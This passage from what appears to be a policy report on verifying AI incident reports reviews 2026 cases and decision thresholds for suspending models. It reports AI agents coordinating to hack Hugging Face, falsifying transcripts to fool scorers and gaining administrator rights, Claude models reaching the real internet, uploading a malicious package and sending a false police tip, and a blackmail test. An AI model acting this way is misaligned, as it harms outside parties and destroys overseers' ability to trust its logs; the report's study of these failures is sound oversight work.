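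METR couldn't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and it couldn't rule out that a few relevant agents were missing from its data. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

### Running the test again may show nothing

A claim about a language model's behavior is hard to check quickly by putting the model in the same situation, because its output varies from run to run and dangerous behavior may be rare. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and about 1,200 of them, at most 6%, found and used the message board.

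Suppose a model attacks an outside system in 2% of its runs. A tester who repeats the test fifty times still has a 36% chance of seeing no attack. The tester would need about 150 runs without an attack to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%. Each run can also produce a long transcript. Most of those METR studied were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

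An average rate can also mislead, because the behavior was concentrated in particular conditions. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. A skeptic who reran the easier tasks with a small budget could therefore miss the behavior and report in good faith that the model was well behaved.

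The runs also weren't independent of each other. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined in. Testing one agent by itself can't reproduce this behavior, because there are no other agents for it to join.

In this case no outsider could rerun anything with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it also removed the most direct way to find out how dangerous the model was. A rule that calls for withdrawing a model should therefore specify who may still test it.

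### A test can make a model look worse or better

ExploitGym tests models on hacking tasks, and OpenAI ran it without the usual protections. After the incident, the company built a new test of how often its models attack infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model had the instructions and software that customers get. If that is right, a report containing only the claim that "OpenAI's model attacked another company" would greatly overstate the danger to an ordinary user.

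OpenAI stands to benefit from that result, and the summer's other incident gives some reason for caution. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), the OpenAI model that entered restricted parts of an Australian government website in June was researching public healthcare costs. A customer might give an agent that kind of task, though this model was also in research use and not on sale.

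A test can also make a model look safer than it is. The agents in July worked hard to make illegitimate solutions look legitimate to the scorer. If they had succeeded, their solutions would have been scored as honest work. A developer that tested the same model one agent at a time would not have learned that hundreds of copies could organize themselves.

### The developer holds the records

METR's researchers could not search OpenAI's systems. They asked for data, and OpenAI decided what to provide. They received about 80 transcripts on their first visit, from July 29 to 31, and about 200 more later. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion.

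To check how complete the set was, the researchers drew random messages from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. For most messages about the attack, they couldn't find it. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and the researchers could link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent.

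Nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding the rest of the evidence, and METR praised its openness. But although both sides cooperated, they worked from less than a third of the evidence for more than two weeks. If they had needed to rule on a disputed claim on August 7, they might have got it badly wrong. A hostile or frightened company could cause a much longer delay without lying.

Even a company willing to cooperate keeps some evidence secret. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty of the more than one hundred verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning in the private report, and redacted details of how the main model was trained. METR said it had flagged every important redaction, but readers have to trust METR where the evidence is missing. Victims have secrets too, such as the live credentials in Hugging Face's attack records, which were one reason the company was glad to analyze the records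 on its own machines.

The amount of material is another difficulty. Nobody could read over a thousand such transcripts in six days, so METR's researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents. One agent overlooked a large part of the data while drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied to protect the attackers, but couldn't rule it out.

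### Falsified transcripts

The logs people usually rely on to settle what a software system did can be false. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, at least 96 out of about 1,300. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to recognize. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and it showed little sign of any plan to mislead human investigators.

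The researchers discovered this only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed it. The later search still missed some cases they knew about from other evidence, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. Many agents had tried to rewrite earlier parts of their own records, but the researchers found none that had succeeded.

OpenAI wrote in its report that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. They may be referring to different records. Neither report explains the discrepancy, and an outsider can't resolve it without access to both sets of logs.

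Transcripts still have some value as evidence. More than nine in ten showed no sign of falsification, and METR reasonably argues that a perfect forgery was unlikely, because if agents had learned to erase every trace, the researchers would have expected to find partly successful attempts, and they found none. But a transcript that an agent could alter needs support from a record that the agent couldn't access.

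This hurts honest companies as well as careless ones. If the anonymous Friday message about a model that copied itself out of its company's servers is false, the company will want to publish the model's transcript for Thursday night to show that nothing happened. After July 2026, a critic can reply that the model may have edited the transcript. The company would then need other evidence to clear itself, such as traffic records from its internet provider.

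Gaps in the record make claims hard to check even when nobody has falsified anything. METR estimated that its final data captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some of the rest was missing because resets of the agents' machines had wiped short stretches of the record. The data is enough to describe what 700 agents did together, but it may not be enough to prove what one agent did during a particular hour.

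### How long it took to find out in 2026

The Australian case was slower than the Hugging Face case at almost every step. On June 18, an OpenAI model got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old test and training runs because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on September 10, 84 days after the event, in an email to a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, adds that the agency read the email the next day, alerted Australia's signals intelligence agency on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

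OpenAI took roughly eight weeks to notice and nearly four to investigate, and the agency took almost two to decide what to do with the news. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologized at the end of September (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*). It said it had meant to finish its inquiry before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

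Waiting for certainty made the facts harder to establish, because the government had evidence that OpenAI lacked, the portal's own records, and couldn't examine them for signs of an intrusion it hadn't heard of. The wish to get the facts right first is still understandable, since a company that wrongly accuses its own model can start a needless panic. In late September the two sides still differed on whether the model had written files to an internal server. Albanese said it had, but OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. Both said there was no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

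Even a thorough search of a model's test runs can miss an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and announced on July 30 that Claude models had hacked three real organizations, the earliest in April, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. The office asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no others. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that the company later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic also took about two months to notice what its model had done in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

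*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory ran. Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The disclosure date gives only an upper limit on how long Google needed to learn the facts, because the company may have known them for weeks before disclosing them.

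These delays probably understate the problem. They come only from incidents that somebody found and published, and the incidents that take longest to find are the least likely to be included. Two of the discoveries also came from special reviews that OpenAI and Anthropic started after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, those discoveries might have come much later or never.

### Which evidence holds up, and how soon it arrives

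In 2026, the affected party's records were the most useful for checking claims, especially when combined with the developer's. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used an AI model to analyze more than 17,000 logged events and reconstruct an attack in hours rather than the usual days. The company published its findings three days after the attack ended. It would have been faster if the first commercial models it tried had not refused to process the attack data, which resembled hacking. But such records rarely identify the attacker, as Hugging Face found. Likewise, officials could see the twenty incomplete forms that an Anthropic model filed on the State Department's visa website, but the forms didn't show that an AI system had filled them in.

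Tamper-resistant logs are the fastest evidence if they exist before the incident. A separate machine writes them, and the agent can't change them. The alerts that mattered in June and July came from monitoring OpenAI's network and accounts, which didn't require reading any transcripts. But an agent that gains administrator rights may be able to reach logs that seemed safe. METR could not rule out that agents had edited the message board on July 19, because they had gained such rights by then and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20. An earlier copy stored elsewhere would have removed that doubt and taken almost no effort.

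When outsiders can reproduce a behavior, that is still the best evidence of what someone could make a model do, as opposed to what it has already done. But they can only try while the model is available.

| Evidence | What it can settle | Main weakness | Time needed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected party's records, matched with the developer's | Whether the event happened and whose model did it | The victim must know whom to ask | Hours to analyze, about a day to match |
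| Logs the agent can't alter | What the agent did | Someone must have set them up beforehand | Minutes to hours |
| Reproduction by outsiders | What someone could make the model do | Says little about past events | Days to weeks; impossible once the model is locked away |
| Outside review of the developer's transcripts | How and why the agents acted | The developer chooses the data and the scope | Four weeks from agreement to publication |
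| The developer's own search of its transcripts | Whether there are signs of an incident | Can miss cases or meet falsified entries | Weeks to months |

The times for tamper-resistant logs are an estimate, since no company has published a case in which such logs alone were enough to settle a dispute. The order would also depend on the claim; for a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported, reproduction should come first.

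Only the first two kinds of evidence are likely to arrive before a decision has to be made, and even good evidence helps only if people know what to do with it. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders correctly identified the test run and the agents' message board but let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

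## Who raises false or exaggerated alarms, and why?

OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, but other alarming stories about AI have turned out to be partly or wholly untrue. Pranksters and advertisers made some of them up. Others began when an official or reporter described a test carelessly, and one began when an AI model filled in a police form. A spoofed alarm is a false alarm that someone raises on purpose, to provoke a response or to discredit the people who handle alarms. The sender's motive matters when someone starts checking, because an engineer who is honestly mistaken will usually answer questions, while a hoaxer tends to vanish.

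### Hoaxers and advertisers

In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer accused a food delivery company of giving its drivers a "desperation score" and hiding well-paid orders from those who would accept bad ones. The post got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it got more than 36 million views on X. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, a reporter says the user replied nine minutes after he made contact. The user sent him a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical paper marked "Confidential" on every page. The reporter says the paper fooled him at first because it was full of charts and formulas he couldn't judge.

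The reporter caught the hoax with fairly simple checks. Google's Gemini can detect an invisible watermark in images made by Google's AI tools, and it found one in the badge. The writer couldn't suggest any colleague who might explain the paper. When the reporter asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the writer said goodbye and later deleted his account. A former ridesharing engineer added that companies don't write down sinister plans this way. The paper also backed up every accusation in the original post, including several unrelated to the paper's supposed subject.

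The reporter writes that for most of his career he would have trusted a document like this because it would have taken so long to forge. An AI model can now write one in minutes. The invented Friday message about an escaped model came with only three screenshots, but its sender could as easily have attached forty pages of server logs, which would have added very little evidence. The watermark check can also miss fakes, since a forger can choose an image generator that leaves no mark Gemini can read. Nobody knows why the sender did it. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, assumed it was a prank.

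The motive is clearer in some stories from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026. According to Business Today (2026), the site claimed more than 1.7 million agent accounts, and it soon filled with posts about machine consciousness and invented religions. Screenshots of agents planning to talk in private spread widely. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher traced two of the three most viral screenshots to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

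Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's finding that people posing as bots wrote many of the viral comments on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tests this more systematically, using the timing of posts. An agent running by itself posts at fairly regular intervals, and a person who steps in makes the intervals irregular. Three of the six viral phenomena in the study began with irregular posters, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The timing of the original posters was inconclusive for two others. The sixth, the anti-human manifestos, had mixed origins, but the manifestos declined more than anything else after the site shut down and restarted, which suggests that people had been behind many of them.

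### Extortionists, hostile states, rivals and campaigners

In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the gang's break-in within four business days. The gang evidently hoped to frighten the company into paying. MeridianLink confirmed that there had been a cyberattack, but the four-day rule had not yet come into force, so the company had not broken it. Even so, an official who dismissed the complaint because criminals had sent it would have ignored a real attack. A thief who had copied an AI model's weights could put the same kind of pressure on its developer, though no such case is publicly documented.

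Hostile states have spread false stories about the AI industry, though not yet about a model escaping. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) surveys new entries in the AI Incident Database. In a case from June 2026, Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, reportedly spread fabricated stories about a data center in Armenia. The survey also lists accounts linked to China that reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns on US AI policy.

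Russia's older methods would work well against an incident team. According to Platformer, Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign two days before the final vote in France's 2017 presidential election. Some were fake, and the real ones made them more convincing. Someone who had stolen genuine logs from an AI company could add a few invented lines in the same way. Mantzarlis points to another Russian operation, Overload, which sends newsrooms bogus leads to waste their time.

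Rival companies and campaign groups also have motives to raise false or exaggerated alarms. A rival may win customers if a government suspends a competitor's model, and a frightening incident helps people who want stricter rules. But there is no well-documented case of either inventing an AI incident. Amazon's report on Fable was disputed but not invented. For now, anyone who suspects a competitor or activist of reporting in bad faith is guessing about motives, and a company under investigation has its own reasons to encourage that suspicion.

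### Exaggeration by officials, journalists and companies

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone. By his account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, so it killed the human operator who kept telling it to hold fire. When its trainers penalized that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published his remarks, and news outlets around the world repeated them. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

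Nobody seems to have lied in this case. Hamilton did not say the story was hypothetical, and his rank made people less inclined to ask whether it was real. Although a senior official with relevant expertise is normally a good source, a rule that gave great weight to the reporter's position would have handled this alarm badly.

Journalists can exaggerate even when every sentence is accurate. Fortune (2025) reported that one of Anthropic's new models "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced". It explained in the next paragraph that testers had placed the model, Claude Opus 4, in a fictional company, let it read that an engineer was having an affair, and prompted it to think about the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. The finding was real and worrying, but someone who saw only the first sentence might think the model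 had blackmailed an actual employee.

Critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating what their models can do. Business Today quotes one critic, Sen, who wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI want people to think they are months away from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) because "it results in free marketing". The motive is plausible, since customers may assume that a frightening model is also capable. But this is Sen's opinion, and there is no well-documented case of a developer inventing an incident for publicity.

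Developers use real incidents to support their policy positions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the pause on September 1 while renewing its call for slower development across the industry. The pause may have been fully justified even if it also helped Anthropic make that case.

### The false homicide tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was taking an automated test in which it had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and included a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything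 destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone.

At 11:27 p.m. the model submitted a tip. It wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The website contained no description of the killer. The model asked the police to contact it but left the name and contact fields blank.

The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), officials did not explain why, so it is hard to know whether the filter would stop a similar message with a plausible name and phone number.

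Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them on October 7, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the same date. Anthropic says it shared the finding on October 8, as soon as its technical review was complete. TechCrunch reported that the company notified the department on October 7 and met with it the next day, so the two dates may refer to different conversations.

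Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on October 9. The police called the delay "unacceptable". By their dates, it lasted 81 days, and Anthropic knew about the tip for only the last nine. A stricter reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by at most those nine days, whereas better monitoring could have shortened it by more than two months.

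Anthropic concluded that the model had apparently been producing example content and had not been trying to mislead anyone, though it said this view might change. This reading is reasonable because the task asked for examples and the model had nothing to gain from lying. But the model's intent makes little difference to the recipient. The police found no sign of a breach, but they objected that an AI system had presented something it made up as a statement from a person who knew something about a killing.

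A model can also repeat such a mistake many times before anyone notices. Aydogan reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026) that an Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's website, one in May and the rest in August. The company told the department about them on October 8. It has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

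### What a false alarm can cost

False alarms do the most damage when people or machines respond automatically. On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell about 1% within minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 lost roughly $136 billion in paper value. Many observers blamed trading programs that react to headlines. Prices recovered within minutes, once the Associated Press and the White House denied the story, but investors who sold at the bottom did not get their money back.

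On the night of April 7, 2017, someone used a radio signal to set off all 156 of Dallas's emergency sirens. They sounded on and off for about an hour and a half. Residents made about 4,400 calls to 911, and some callers, including any with real emergencies, waited several minutes for an answer. City workers stopped the noise by shutting down the whole system, so for a time Dallas had no sirens to warn of a tornado.

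AI has made it easier to fake a convincing emergency. In October 2025 young people used image generators to add a homeless stranger to photos of their own homes, then sent the pictures to their parents. Some parents called the police, who sent officers to look for the intruder. The OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* collects more than thirty articles about the prank in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, but does not give the total number of calls. The parents who called were sincere, so a dispatcher listening for signs of lying would not have detected the hoax.

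Other people have used such images more deliberately. Atherton lists a Florida case from that month in which someone used an image made with ChatGPT to support false reports of burglary and sexual battery. He also lists an apparently AI-generated picture that misled officials in Daejeon, South Korea, as they searched for an escaped wolf in April 2026.

His list also includes a case closer to the suspension of an AI model. A threat report that the security firm Koi Security produced with AI assistance allegedly got MeetingTV's web domains blocked. An organization in that position has to persuade whoever blocked it to reverse the decision, which can take much longer than correcting a tweet, as Anthropic found with Fable.

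### Real incidents that developers play down

The opposite deception is to deny a real incident, make it sound minor or keep quiet about it. An honest company can also understate an incident because it publishes before it understands what happened, and outsiders often can't tell whether the understatement was deliberate.

Anthropic's accounts of its own summer incidents changed considerably. On July 30, when it disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, it blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the post reflected its current understanding and that it would make corrections.

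By September Anthropic had also faulted the models for tending to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and for being willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the situation as a simulation despite clear evidence that it was real.

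Both explanations can be true, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding the second in July. But the difference would have mattered to another company deciding what to do in August. If it believed that a network setting had caused the break-ins, it would have checked its network settings and kept using the model.

OpenAI's July account of the Hugging Face attack likewise left out the agents' message board. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, points out that no US rule required OpenAI to publish the detailed account that followed. A less forthcoming developer could have published only the July account. OpenAI and Google disclosed other incidents only weeks or months after they happened.

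Companies have good reasons to disclose less about incidents. Hoefer notes that a candid report may describe which safeguards failed and what engineers knew at the time, which would be very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company about to sell shares also benefits if people think its models are powerful but under control, so it has a reason to exaggerate their abilities and play down incidents. Anthropic, for example, filed for a stock market listing in October.

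Anthropic wrote in its October report that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". That may well be right, but the company was judging itself. Outsiders can't easily check the claim because Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organizations, partly at their request. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for independent verification.

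Flat denials are harder to assess, because a false one that succeeds leaves no evidence to find. They are also often true. The Air Force denied the drone test, Uber Eats and DoorDash denied the Reddit story, and the available evidence supports all three denials. A denial alone is therefore weak evidence about whether an incident happened.

AI tools can make a false denial more persuasive. Atherton lists cases from March 2026 in which the chatbot Grok reportedly labeled a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake, and both Grok and Gemini reportedly misidentified an authentic photograph of graves as a picture of an unrelated disaster. A company that wanted to dismiss a real screenshot might need to try only a few chatbots before one wrongly labeled it fake.

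### How common each kind is

A decision-maker would want to know what share of AI incident reports turn out to be false, preferably for each kind of sender. There is no publicly available figure for that share, either overall or by sender, or for the share of real incidents that developers conceal.

The incident collections that look like a substitute have other purposes. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May through July 2026, including 25 about influence operations and 11 about AI agents and cybersecurity. Atherton warns against treating such numbers as a measure of how often incidents happen. The batch includes many cases from Kosovo because he decided to research Kosovo, and it omits several important agent incidents from late July because he processed them after the cutoff.

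The OECD monitor, which uses AI to classify news articles, labels the prank with the homeless stranger an "incident" in one article, a "hazard" in another and "complementary information" in a third. A count of these labels would therefore depend on how journalists phrased their stories.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet. This gives some idea of how rare the most serious events are among everything its models do, but not of how many of the reports the company receives are true.

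Late or incomplete public accounts of real incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are easier to find than a well-documented forgery about an escaped model. This is some reason to take reports seriously. But the true proportions could be very different, because a company has little reason to announce that it received forged screenshots and recognized them as fake, and it will not announce an incident it has successfully hidden.

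## How likely must a danger be before emergency action is worth its cost?

A company that receives an AI incident report can work out how likely the danger must be for a particular action to be worth taking. It can't look up how likely the danger actually is, because nobody knows what share of these reports are true. To start, it needs to estimate only the cost of the action and the harm the action would avert.

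### The action threshold

Suppose an action costs K whether or not the report is true, and prevents harm H if the report is true. If the probability that the report is true is p, a company that acts loses K, and a company that does nothing expects to lose p × H. Acting has the lower expected loss when p × H is greater than K, which means p is greater than K/H. This ratio is the action threshold.

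Suppose an anonymous writer warns an AI company on a Friday evening that criminals can make its most popular model break into banks, and will do so all weekend. Suspending the model for 48 hours would cost $50 million in refunds and lost business, but would give engineers time to build a filter against the trick. If the warning is true, the suspension would avert $5 billion in damage. The threshold is $50 million divided by $5 billion, or 1%, so the suspension is worth its cost if the warning is more than 1% likely to be true.

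So the company should suspend the model even if it is fairly sure the warning is false, just as people insure their houses against fire without expecting them to burn down.

Doctors reason the same way about patients who may be ill. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, divide the cost of treating a healthy patient by the sum of that cost and the cost of missing a sick one. Their formula looks different because it counts only the cost of mistakes. In the bank case, suspending the model over a false report is a $50 million mistake. Ignoring a true report is a $4.95 billion mistake, which is the $5 billion loss minus the $50 million saved by not suspending the model. Dividing $50 million by the sum of the two, $5 billion, again gives 1%.

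Since K and H describe a particular action, each action needs its own threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives two medical extremes. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. The bank case has a similar range:

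| Action | Cost | Harm averted if the report is true | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the usage logs | $10,000 | $100 million | 0.01% |
| Suspend the model for 48 hours | $50 million | $5 billion | 1% |
| Withdraw the model permanently | $500 million | $5 billion | 10% |

These thresholds compare each action with doing nothing. If a suspension would avert the whole $5 billion, withdrawal would cost $450 million more without improving safety, however likely the danger is. Withdrawal becomes attractive only if the danger would last beyond the weekend.

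The threshold also depends on whose costs count. If the company would bear only $1 billion of the damage to the banks, its private threshold is 5%, five times the threshold for society. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a more general form of this mismatch, in which the benefits of preparing for AI emergencies are spread across many people but the costs fall on those who must slow down or hold back a product. A government that orders a shutdown and pays almost none of the cost is biased toward setting the threshold too low.

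### From a report to a probability

To compare a report with the threshold, the company needs a value for p. If one in 1,000 reports of this general kind is true, the odds that a typical one is true are 1 to 999.

This report also quotes an internal error message that customers never see. Suppose such a detail appears in 40% of true reports and 2% of false ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 40/2, or 20. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio. The new odds are 20 to 999, so p is 20/1,019, or about 2%.

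That probability is between 1% and 10%, so the company should suspend the model but not withdraw it. The expected damage from doing nothing is about $98 million, nearly twice the cost of suspending the model.

Any one suspension will probably turn out to have been unnecessary, because only about one in 51 such reports is true. A company that follows this policy will spend $2.55 billion on 51 suspensions to avert $5 billion of damage once. Its executives will have to defend the 50 false alarms, so they should agree on the arithmetic before the first one.

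Withdrawal would need more evidence. A second, independent source with a likelihood ratio of about 6 would push p just past 10%.

### When a check is worth the delay

Now suppose the company can wait before deciding. Its engineers can search the usage records for the attack, which will take six hours and establish whether the danger is real. If it is, the delay forfeits a tenth of H, or $500 million, because the criminals keep working during the search.

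There is a 2% chance that the warning is true. If the company checks first and the warning is true, it loses $500 million to the delay and then pays $50 million for the suspension. If the warning is false, it loses nothing. The expected cost of checking first is 2% of $550 million, or about $11 million, while suspending at once costs $50 million, so the company should check first.

It should wait for a conclusive answer as long as waiting loses less than about half of H. A more likely danger would justify less delay. If p were above about 9%, even the six-hour check would lead to a greater expected loss than suspending immediately.

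Some reports are too improbable to be worth checking. If the search costs $1 million in staff time, it is worth running only when p is above about 0.02%. A company therefore has two thresholds when a check is available, one for starting the check and one for acting without it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer introduced this pair of thresholds to medicine.

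### When the check can't settle anything

Now suppose the criminals have divided their work among thousands of accounts, and each request looks harmless. The search takes the same six hours, and p is still about 2% at the end. The delay has cost 2% of $500 million, or about $10 million, and the company still has to pay $50 million for the suspension.

A rule about unresolvable reports is mainly for cases where nobody can establish the truth in time. The company then has to compare p with K/H using the evidence it already has. If a quick search could settle the question, few people would object to running it, and the company would then know what to do. In 2026, only records from the affected party and logs that the AI system couldn't alter were likely to settle the question quickly, and a company may have neither.

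Waiting also weakens the case for acting later. After six hours the suspension can avert only $4.5 billion, and its threshold has risen to 1.1%. If the avertable damage keeps falling by a tenth of the original H every six hours, the threshold reaches 2% after 30 hours. By then the suspension is no longer worth its cost, although the evidence hasn't changed. By waiting, the company has failed to prevent about $49 million in expected damage, nearly what the suspension would have cost on Friday.

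Many checks provide information but can't change the decision. Suppose the search finds nothing suspicious in 90% of false alarms and in 60% of real attacks. A clean result would lower p from 2% to 1.3%, still above the 1.1% threshold for suspension. A suspicious result would raise p to 7.4%, still too low for withdrawal. The company would suspend the model either way, so it should do that before starting the search. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies the same standard to medical tests, which are useful only if the result is likely to influence treatment.

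Engineers may not know beforehand whether a search will be conclusive. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile if the search has at least a 20% chance of being conclusive. This assumes that the chance is the same whether or not the danger is real. If attackers can hide their tracks, the search is less likely to be conclusive when the danger is real, which makes waiting less worthwhile.

### General theories of when to stop gathering evidence

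Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed sequential testing. An investigator who uses his method collects observations one at a time and multiplies their likelihood ratios. *(Sequential) Joint Detection and Estimation* (2026) describes how the investigator stops and accepts the hypothesis if the running product crosses an upper limit, or rejects it if the product crosses a lower limit, and otherwise collects another observation.

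The limits depend on the error rates the investigator will tolerate. If α is the chance of a false alarm and β the chance of a miss, Wald's approximate upper and lower limits are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). A team that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a miss would stop at about 20 or 1/95. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) recounts Wald and Wolfowitz's proof that no test with equal or smaller error rates needs fewer observations on average.

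A test with a 5% false-alarm rate can mislead a team that receives mostly false reports. If only one of 1,000 reports were true, about 50 false reports would pass the test along with it, so a report that passed would have about a 2% chance of being true. The team would still have to weigh that chance against the costs.

When an organization chooses what rates of false suspensions and missed dangers it will tolerate, it also implies how bad it considers one mistake relative to the other, even if it doesn't mean to. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) shows how to calculate error limits from the relative harm of the two mistakes, and how to work out the relative harm that chosen limits imply. For example, a company that tolerates almost no false suspensions is treating them as much worse than missed dangers.

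Wald's method has no deadline, but Foo and Chang show how to add one by working backward from the last stage, when a doctor can only treat or not treat. At each earlier stage, the doctor compares the expected loss from deciding now with the cost of the next test plus the expected loss from deciding well afterward. When they applied this to four sets of patient records, more testing justified the delay in some and an early decision was better in others.

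Quickest detection is the problem of noticing when a stream of data changes at an unknown moment, as a server's traffic might after a break-in. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe the aim as the shortest average delay for a given limit on false alarms. Under standard assumptions, the best rule is to keep updating the probability that the change has already happened and raise the alarm when it passes a fixed level.

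In their simulations, cutting the false-alarm probability from about 6% to 0.6% raised the average delay from 9 observations to 14. Cutting it by another factor of ten added about five more. If a company's network monitor takes a reading every second, the company can set a very strict limit on false alarms and lose only a few seconds. These theories are most useful for such automated monitors and offer less help with a report that arrives once and can't be followed up, such as a single anonymous message.

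### An experiment on gathering evidence or acting

Ruzbahani (2026), in *Gather or Act?*, tested such decisions in a simulated chemical plant. In the main scenario, a group of sensor readings has frozen. The cause is either a failed network link, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or a failed hardware module, which takes an hour to replace. If the operator makes the wrong repair, the plant keeps drifting toward an emergency shutdown. A two-minute trace of the link identifies the cause with 97% accuracy.

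The simulation covered 1,990 incidents and 9,908 decision points. At each point, Ruzbahani saved the state of the plant, tried every candidate action from that state, and recorded the costs over the next three hours. He also reran the ambiguous incidents with the other possible cause and weighted the two outcomes by how likely each cause was, given what the operator had seen. The "stress" set contained more hard cases, and about half of its incidents had no backup channel for the readings.

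| Ambiguous decisions | Gathering evidence was best, judged with the true cause known | Gathering evidence was best, judged by what the operator knew |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary set | 1.6% | 15.5% |
| Stress set, with backup | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| Stress set, without backup | 1.8% | 33.1% |
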